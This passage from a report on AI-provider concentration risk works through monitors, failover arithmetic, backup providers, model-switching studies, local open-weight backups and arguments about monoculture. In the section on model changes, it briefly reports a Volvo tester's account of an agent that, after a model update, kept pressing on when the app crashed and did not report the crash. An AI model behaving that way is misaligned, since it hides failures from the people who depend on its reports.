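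The firm could require two signals, such as errors in its own gateway and complaints on a public tracker, to agree before it calls anyone. If the two have the same accuracy and make mistakes independently, the firm will get a false alarm about every ten days, and more than four alerts in five will be real, but the monitor will catch 90% of failures instead of 95%. These figures don't hold if both signals come from the same status page, because they will be wrong at the same time.

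Alerts about slow signals cause much less fatigue if the limits are sensible. A sector might have a handful of important hosting changes in a year, so a supervisor can examine each one. But if these alerts go to the same inbox as hundreds of messages about brief errors, the one about P could easily go unread.

#### Monitors that fail with the service

A monitor can also depend on the infrastructure it is supposed to watch. On 12 June 2025, a faulty change brought down much of Google Cloud. According to the *Incident Review* by the software company GitLab, GitLab's services began to fail at 17:50 UTC, but Google did not acknowledge the incident on its status page until 18:49. ThousandEyes (2025), which measures internet services from outside, first observed the outage at around 18:00. Google's acknowledgement was delayed because the outage had also taken down the system it used to publish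 notices, according to a Google report that the ticketing software company Ventrata copied to its own status page.

Customers who relied only on that page for warning would have waited almost an hour. Those who ran their own monitors on Google Cloud might have received no alert at all and could have mistaken the lack of alerts for normal operation.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends every minute to a second system elsewhere. If the messages stop, the second system sends an alert. The second system needs its own power, network connection and way of reaching people. If firm 1 ran its monitor in P and the second system in Q, the second system could still send an alert after a fire at P. But if both used the same sign-in service or messaging app, one fault there could stop both from sending alerts.

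Frequent health checks can themselves cause failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that connects applications to AI models, describes one such fault in the gateway LiteLLM. Each automatic health check made the gateway query its database and blocked all other requests until the reply arrived. Such checks can run every ten seconds, so they caused repeated, very brief outages.

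Cen and colleagues find documents for their supply chain map through Google Search and extract the relationships with an OpenAI model, so the map depends on two of the most central companies in it. Losing either service for a few hours would hardly affect the map, because it groups data by month. But it would be a serious mistake to use an OpenAI model in a monitor that has to interpret status notices during an OpenAI outage, because the model could be unavailable.

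Firms can find many of these faults by testing the monitor as they would test a backup. An engineer could enter a fictitious hosting contract that moves C to P in a test copy of the records, and see whether the right person gets a message and knows what to do. The engineer could then switch off the monitor without telling anyone and time how long it takes someone to notice.

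## Whether using several providers reduces the risk

An alert about concentration is useful only if the firm can then make failure less likely or less harmful. The obvious response is to add a second provider, but the benefit depends on how the firm uses it. Suppose a firm sends all its requests through gateway G to model provider A, which runs in data centre P, and then adds provider C, which runs in data centre Q. The table uses the failure rates from firm 1's fault tree and assumes that C and Q are as reliable as A and P.

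| How the firm uses A and C | HHI of its requests | Hours a year that an application is down |
|---|---|---|
| Half of its applications run on each | 0.50 | 70 |
| Every application needs both, for example because C checks A's answers | 0.50 | 131 |
| A does all the work and C takes over when A fails | 0.99 | 9 |

A limit on the HHI would favour the first two arrangements over the third, even though the third has by far the least downtime. The first has one advantage over relying on A alone, because a failure at A stops only half of the firm's applications. The second is worse than having one provider.

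### Moving firm 1's backup from B to C

Firm 1 expected 26.5 hours of downtime a year with A as its main provider and B as its backup. Most of that came from P, which was a minimal cut set on its own because both providers ran there. If C replaces B, the calculation becomes:

service down = G + (A + P) × (C + Q)

0.001 + (0.007 × 0.007) = 0.00105, or 9.2 hours a year

The gateway accounts for 8.8 of those hours. In the other 26 minutes, A's side and C's side happen to fail together. Firm 1 had two providers both before and after the change, so the whole gain comes from the second building.

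| Firm 1's arrangement | Providers | Sites | Hours down a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone in P | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| A with copies in P and Q | 1 | 2 | 53 |
| A and B in P | 2 | 1 | 26.5 |
| A, B and another provider, all in P | 3 | 1 | 26.3 |
| A in P, C in Q | 2 | 2 | 9.2 |
| A and B in P, C in Q | 3 | 2 | 8.9 |

Adding a third provider in P would save 13 minutes a year, while moving the backup to Q would save more than 17 hours. Using two data centres isn't enough by itself, though, because if A ran the copies in both, a fault in A's software could still stop both copies.

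Once C is in place, firm 1 should address the gateway's failures before it considers a third provider. The gateway fails four times a year. If firm 1 connected directly to a provider within an hour of each failure, the total would fall from 9.2 hours to about 4.4.

### A model of cloud outages

The best-known attempt to calculate how backups affect a whole sector is *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*, an article published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Asensio, Bouveret and Harris (2021) modelled 20 clearing members, the firms that deal directly with a clearing house. They assumed that trouble at one or two firms is manageable but that the system is in danger if three or more are down at once.

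In the model, a working system has a fixed chance of failing each hour, and a failed one has a fixed chance of recovering. The share of time it is down is therefore:

share of time down = chance of failing / (chance of failing + chance of recovering)

The article gives the first two columns of figures below, and the others follow from them.

| | Chance of failing in an hour | Chance of recovering in an hour | Outages a year | Average length | Share of time down |
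|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's own systems | 0.18% | 78% | 16 | 1.3 hours | 0.23% |
| A cloud provider | 0.056% | 24% | 5 | 4.2 hours | 0.23% |

On these figures, cloud outages are rarer but longer, and a firm loses about the same amount of time either way. The difference is that a cloud provider's customers all lose it together. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

- If every firm runs its own systems, there are 1,140 ways to choose three firms out of 20, so the chance that three are down at a given moment is about 1,140 × 0.0023³, or 0.0014%.
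- If four clouds have five firms each, any cloud outage is enough. The chance is about 4 × 0.0023, or 0.93%.
- If every firm also has a backup with another cloud, two clouds must fail together. There are six possible pairs, so the chance is about 6 × 0.0023², or 0.0033%.

Moving to the cloud therefore makes a dangerous outage about 670 times as likely without backups and about twice as likely with them. Asensio and colleagues report that an outage becomes around a thousand times as likely without backups and stays roughly as likely as before with them.

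The article's ratios cover only outages of at least two hours, a condition the rough calculation leaves out. Adding it to the same rounded inputs gives much larger ratios, because three separate firms rarely all stay down that long. The article is also inconsistent about whether there are four clouds or five, and whether the danger starts at three firms or four. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight. A backup cuts the risk by a factor of about 300 to 400 with or without the two-hour condition, so that estimate is more stable.

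That benefit depends on the model's assumptions that firms can switch instantly and that the clouds' outages are independent. If a tenth of each cloud's outages came from a cause that stopped all four, the risk with backups would be nearly 19 times the original level instead of about twice. Asensio and colleagues acknowledge that shared weaknesses would make backups less effective, but they expect different security methods and locations to limit those weaknesses. That expectation is less reassuring for providers such as A and B, which share a building.

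The data were also limited. Failure rates for firms came from ten clearing houses, used as proxies for their members, and those for clouds came from Google Cloud alone. The model treats firms' own outages as independent, which, according to the article, overstates the extra risk from the cloud.

Asensio and colleagues found that when only long outages are dangerous, faster repairs can be more useful than fewer failures. In their model, about 15% of cloud outages last eight hours or more. Doubling the hourly chance of recovery reduces this to 1%, whereas halving the number of outages only halves the number of long ones. A sector could therefore reduce its risk without adding suppliers if its existing ones restored service faster.

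The article also explains that firms may buy too few backups because a bank pays the full cost of its own backup, while the whole market benefits from avoiding a simultaneous outage. It suggests that authorities may therefore need to require backups.

### The case for fewer suppliers

Banks have argued against such a rule. *State of Cloud Adoption in Europe* (2022), from the finance trade body AFME, says that requiring banks to use several clouds could increase systemic concentration risk. This could happen if every bank had to find a second large supplier and most chose the same one. In the invented sector, C is the only provider outside P that sells to other firms, so a rule requiring a backup at another site would send all seven of P's firms to C.

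A second supplier may be much less reliable than the first, because large companies can afford more engineers and spare equipment. How much this matters depends on whether the suppliers fail independently. If they do, two suppliers that are each down 3% of the time would both be down only 0.09% of the time, slightly less than one excellent supplier that is down 0.1% of the time. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime had a shared cause, both would be down 0.37% of the time, and the firm would have less downtime with the excellent supplier alone.

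The Financial Stability Board notes that using several providers adds complexity. A firm with two providers has to maintain two sets of contracts, access keys and tests, and the software that switches between them can fail too. For example, Firm 1's gateway makes the backup possible but causes nearly all the remaining downtime.

Using several providers can weaken security even as it improves availability. A backup keeps the service running if either provider works, but a claims file sent to both can leak from either one. If each provider had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, a firm that shared its files with three would have nearly a 3% chance. The gateway may also hold the access keys for all of them, so an attack like the one on LiteLLM could expose every account at once.

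Supporters of concentration can argue that one well-run supplier gives most firms better service on most days. VoxEU's *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud* accepts much of this, but argues that greater stability in the short and medium term comes with a higher chance of a catastrophe. The column also expects governments' own operations, defence and physical infrastructure to get cloud capacity before finance does in a crisis. Contracts with more suppliers would not solve this problem, since a bank with three suppliers could have to wait behind those users at all three.

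### When every customer switches at once

Suppose C has capacity for five firms, including its own two. If the seven firms in P test their backups on different days, every test succeeds. But if all seven switch to C at once after a fire and C shares its capacity equally, four in nine requests fail, including requests from firms 8 and 9, whose provider was working normally. If C can't limit the traffic, it may stop serving anyone.

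Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that outsourcing rules govern each firm's relationship with its supplier and can't address what happens when many institutions activate their continuity plans at the same time. On 3 September 2026, users moving from Claude and Grok may have made ChatGPT's outage worse, and most of them probably had no continuity plan.

The way software retries failed requests can also prolong an overload. Pandey and Singh (2026) tested failover with 100 simultaneous conversations in *ContinuityBench*. In one trial, the backup was a free Google service that accepted 15 requests a minute. At that rate, even an orderly queue of 100 requests would take nearly seven minutes to clear. But the software resent each rejected request after exactly two seconds, so they all arrived together again. The backup never recovered, and the system eventually crashed.

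The usual remedy is to make each request wait longer after every failure, with a random extra delay so that requests don't all return at once. This stopped the crashes, but it doesn't add capacity to the backup. Firms can pay to reserve capacity, though C would have to keep enough for all seven to protect them against the loss of P.

### What happens when the model changes

Even when there is enough capacity, a substitute model may do the work differently. In *Build or Adopt?* (2026), Khoee, Fu and colleagues measured this at Volvo, where AI agents test vehicle touchscreens. They changed the model but kept the same harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. The table shows the range of success rates across two models, or three for Google Maps.

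| Tasks | Volvo's custom-built harness | OpenCode, a general-purpose harness |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's step-by-step tests | 58–61% | 55–57% |
| Open-ended tasks in Booking.com | 27–29% | 31% |
| Open-ended tasks in Google Maps | 53–73% | 80–87% |

The choice of model made little difference in Volvo's own tests, which spelled out each step. It mattered most when an agent with a custom-built harness had to work out its own steps in Google Maps. A firm that wants to be able to switch models could therefore write more detailed instructions or use a general-purpose harness. But on Volvo's tests, model requests cost 2.6 to 10.7 times as much per task with the general-purpose harnesses, and one of them, Claude Code, ran only Anthropic's models in the study.

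An average can also hide a serious change. One Volvo tester told Khoee and colleagues that after a model update, the agent kept trying to finish its task when the app crashed instead of reporting the crash, even though reporting crashes is a testing tool's main job.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a full model replacement at the software company Verint. Claude 3 Haiku, the model behind Verint's question-answering service, was about to be withdrawn. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month. On Verint's own test questions, the estimated change in correct answers ranged from a fall of 9.3 percentage points to a rise of 12.8, depending on the replacement. Because there were only 51 questions, these estimates are uncertain by several points either way.

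Two open-weight models from OpenAI failed an earlier stage because they did not consistently produce output in the format Verint's software needed. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt. The old prompt otherwise worked well with new models, and when the team tried rewriting it for one of the candidates, no version was clearly better.

Other studies of moving prompts between models had mixed results:

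- In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), advice drawn from a model's own work improved its results by 3.5 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for advice from another model.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts tuned for one model changed another's accuracy by an average of −1.4%, but they also changed about one in ten of its individual answers.
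- In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened prompts from two models worked on all five of the others tested, while a prompt from a third worked on none.
- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%.

These results suggest that a prompt will usually still work after a switch but will occasionally fail completely, so a firm has to test its own prompts. It can limit the damage by putting essential rules in ordinary code. In *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), the written answers varied when the model changed, but the checks on sources and prohibited content still worked. If a model's output was invalid, the software wrote the answer using a simpler, fixed method.

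The cost of testing is a fair objection to keeping a backup model, but firms already bear part of that cost when they replace withdrawn models. Casey and colleagues report that Verint has had to do this about every 12 months. A firm that is testing replacements could approve the runner-up as its backup for much less than a separate project would cost.

#### Switching in the middle of a task

Pandey and Singh also tested whether a conversation can continue after a switch to another provider. They simulated 750 failures of an OpenAI model and sent the conversations to an Anthropic model, which then had to recall a fact from the first message. It succeeded 744 times when it received the whole conversation and never when it received only the last message.

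The 0% result is unsurprising, because the researchers had removed the fact from what the backup model received. It doesn't measure how existing gateways behave, since many applications already send the whole conversation with each request. Both researchers work for Metriqual, which sells a gateway. Their experiment is good evidence that simple facts can be passed to a backup model, but it doesn't test whether that model can finish a difficult job.

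*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when one model takes over from another partway through a longer job, such as a series of purchases in which each choice limits the next. A weaker model that took over from a stronger one generally did better than if it had done the whole job itself, while a stronger model that took over from a weaker one generally did worse. The new model tended to copy the old one's habits, such as short search queries or a lack of checking.

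If a firm's backup is weaker than its main model, the main model may still perform badly after it returns, because it continues from the backup's records. Replacing the weak model's records with summaries raised one strong model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, which was still below its score without a switch. A firm may do better to restart unfinished jobs once the main service is back.

### Open-weight models on a firm's own machines

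The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones, but that gap may not matter for a backup that only has to keep essential work going for a few hours. Verint chose the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as its main replacement because it answered more questions correctly than the old model, cost less and was available in every region the company needed. The old model was a fairly small closed one, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how well Qwen3-32B would handle harder work.

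An open-weight model can also benefit from better software around it. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches a group's collection of scientific papers. With one open-weight model, the assistant answered 87% of 199 questions correctly, compared with 39% for the model alone. The general pattern held for three models, including one with 20 billion parameters that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Two of the models still did well without any outside network access, which is a good test for a backup.

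Fischer and colleagues also advise groups to repeat the tests after changing the model. They cite an earlier benchmark, AstaBench, in which the newer GPT-5 slightly improved a general-purpose agent but made three specialised agents worse.

Larger models need much more hardware. The memory needed just to store a model is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 20 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, needs about 10 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. With the same compression, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, which takes several data-centre chips. Serving many users at once takes more memory and computing power. A firm that buys enough hardware for its normal traffic will leave most of that hardware idle unless it has less urgent work to run there.

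Even an unreliable local backup can be useful if it avoids the main service's weak points. Suppose firm 1's own machines are down 2% of the time, nearly three times as much as C, but its application can reach them without the gateway. Both routes would fail together 0.008 × 0.02, or 0.016%, of the time, which is 1.4 hours a year, compared with 9.2 hours with C. The local model would also keep running if a provider went bankrupt or withdrew its service.

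A local model can still have the same hidden flaws or vulnerable software as other firms' copies. If the firm rents its machines in P, a fire there would destroy the backup too.

### The defence of monoculture

Arguments for using several suppliers often borrow from the debate about algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same algorithm to make decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the common objections to a single shared algorithm either fail or are not decisive. The paper mostly discusses hiring, so only some of its arguments apply to outages.

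Critics fear that if all firms use the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whichever algorithms the firms use. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both use the same randomly chosen ranking, any given candidate misses out in two of the six possible cases, or one in three. If they use separate rankings, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible cases, which is also one in three.

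The number of firms that an outage can stop isn't fixed. If ten firms use one model and it goes down, all ten stop. Hedden and Raghavan give a closer comparison, film awards. They note that every award could go to the same actor, so judges who shared a ranking would probably exclude more actors than judges who ranked them differently.

The paper's arguments about whether applicants can improve their chances, or cheat an algorithm, also concern only decisions about people. Others carry over to outages at least in part:

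- **Independence.** Hedden and Raghavan object that models showing the benefits of variety often assume independent errors, although people and algorithms make many of the same mistakes. The same objection applies to calculations that treat two providers' outages as independent.
- **Inspection.** They argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when there is only one algorithm. Engineers can likewise repair a fault for everyone at once, although a faulty update also reaches everyone at once.
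- **Market forces.** A firm can gain by looking for good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. A bank can also win customers by staying open when its rivals are down, but that reward doesn't cover the harm that simultaneous outages do to everyone else.
- **Combining algorithms.** In their simulations, one system that averaged many separate estimates chose better candidates than firms using those estimates separately. For outages, the design of the combined system matters more than its accuracy. If it needs answers from five models that are each down 0.7% of the time, it will be down about 3.4% of the time. If it can work with whichever models are available, it will be more reliable than any one of them, though whatever combines the answers becomes a single point of failure.

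Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of experimentation perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If everyone shares the same information and chooses what looks best today, an unlucky start can make them all abandon the better option. In their model, separate groups identify the better option more often. This could apply to suppliers, since a sector that never tries a second one won't learn whether it is more reliable. But this benefit comes from what firms learn over years and wouldn't help them during an outage.

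### Measuring backups that work

A measure that rewards useful changes has to credit a backup only for the failures it would survive, and only from the time it takes over. One simple version adds up the hours a firm would lose to each cause:

hours lost to a cause = failures a year × hours lost each time

If the cause of an outage doesn't affect the backup provider, the firm loses service for the length of the outage or the tested switching time, whichever is shorter. If the backup fails too, the firm loses service for the whole outage.

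Suppose A's software fails 22 times a year, for two hours each time, and P fails twice a year, for just under nine hours each time. The table leaves out the rare times when the main service and the backup fail at the same time from separate causes.

| Firm 1's backup | Hours lost to A's software | Hours lost to P | Hours lost to G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B in P, tested switch of 10 minutes | 3.7 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 30 |
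| C in Q, tested switch of 10 minutes | 3.7 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| C in Q, but adapting the application takes three weeks | 43.8 | 17.5 | 8.8 | 70 |

Firm 1 has contracts with two providers in every row, so counting suppliers would make the three arrangements look the same. The last arrangement gives no protection against outages of a few hours, but it would shorten the disruption if A closed for good.

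To fill in the table, the firm has to know where each provider runs and what else could stop both. It also needs to time a switch to the backup under a normal day's traffic and check the quality of the backup's answers. A supervisor could then ask all seven firms that name C as their backup to switch on the same morning, because separate tests would not reveal that C has capacity for only three of them.
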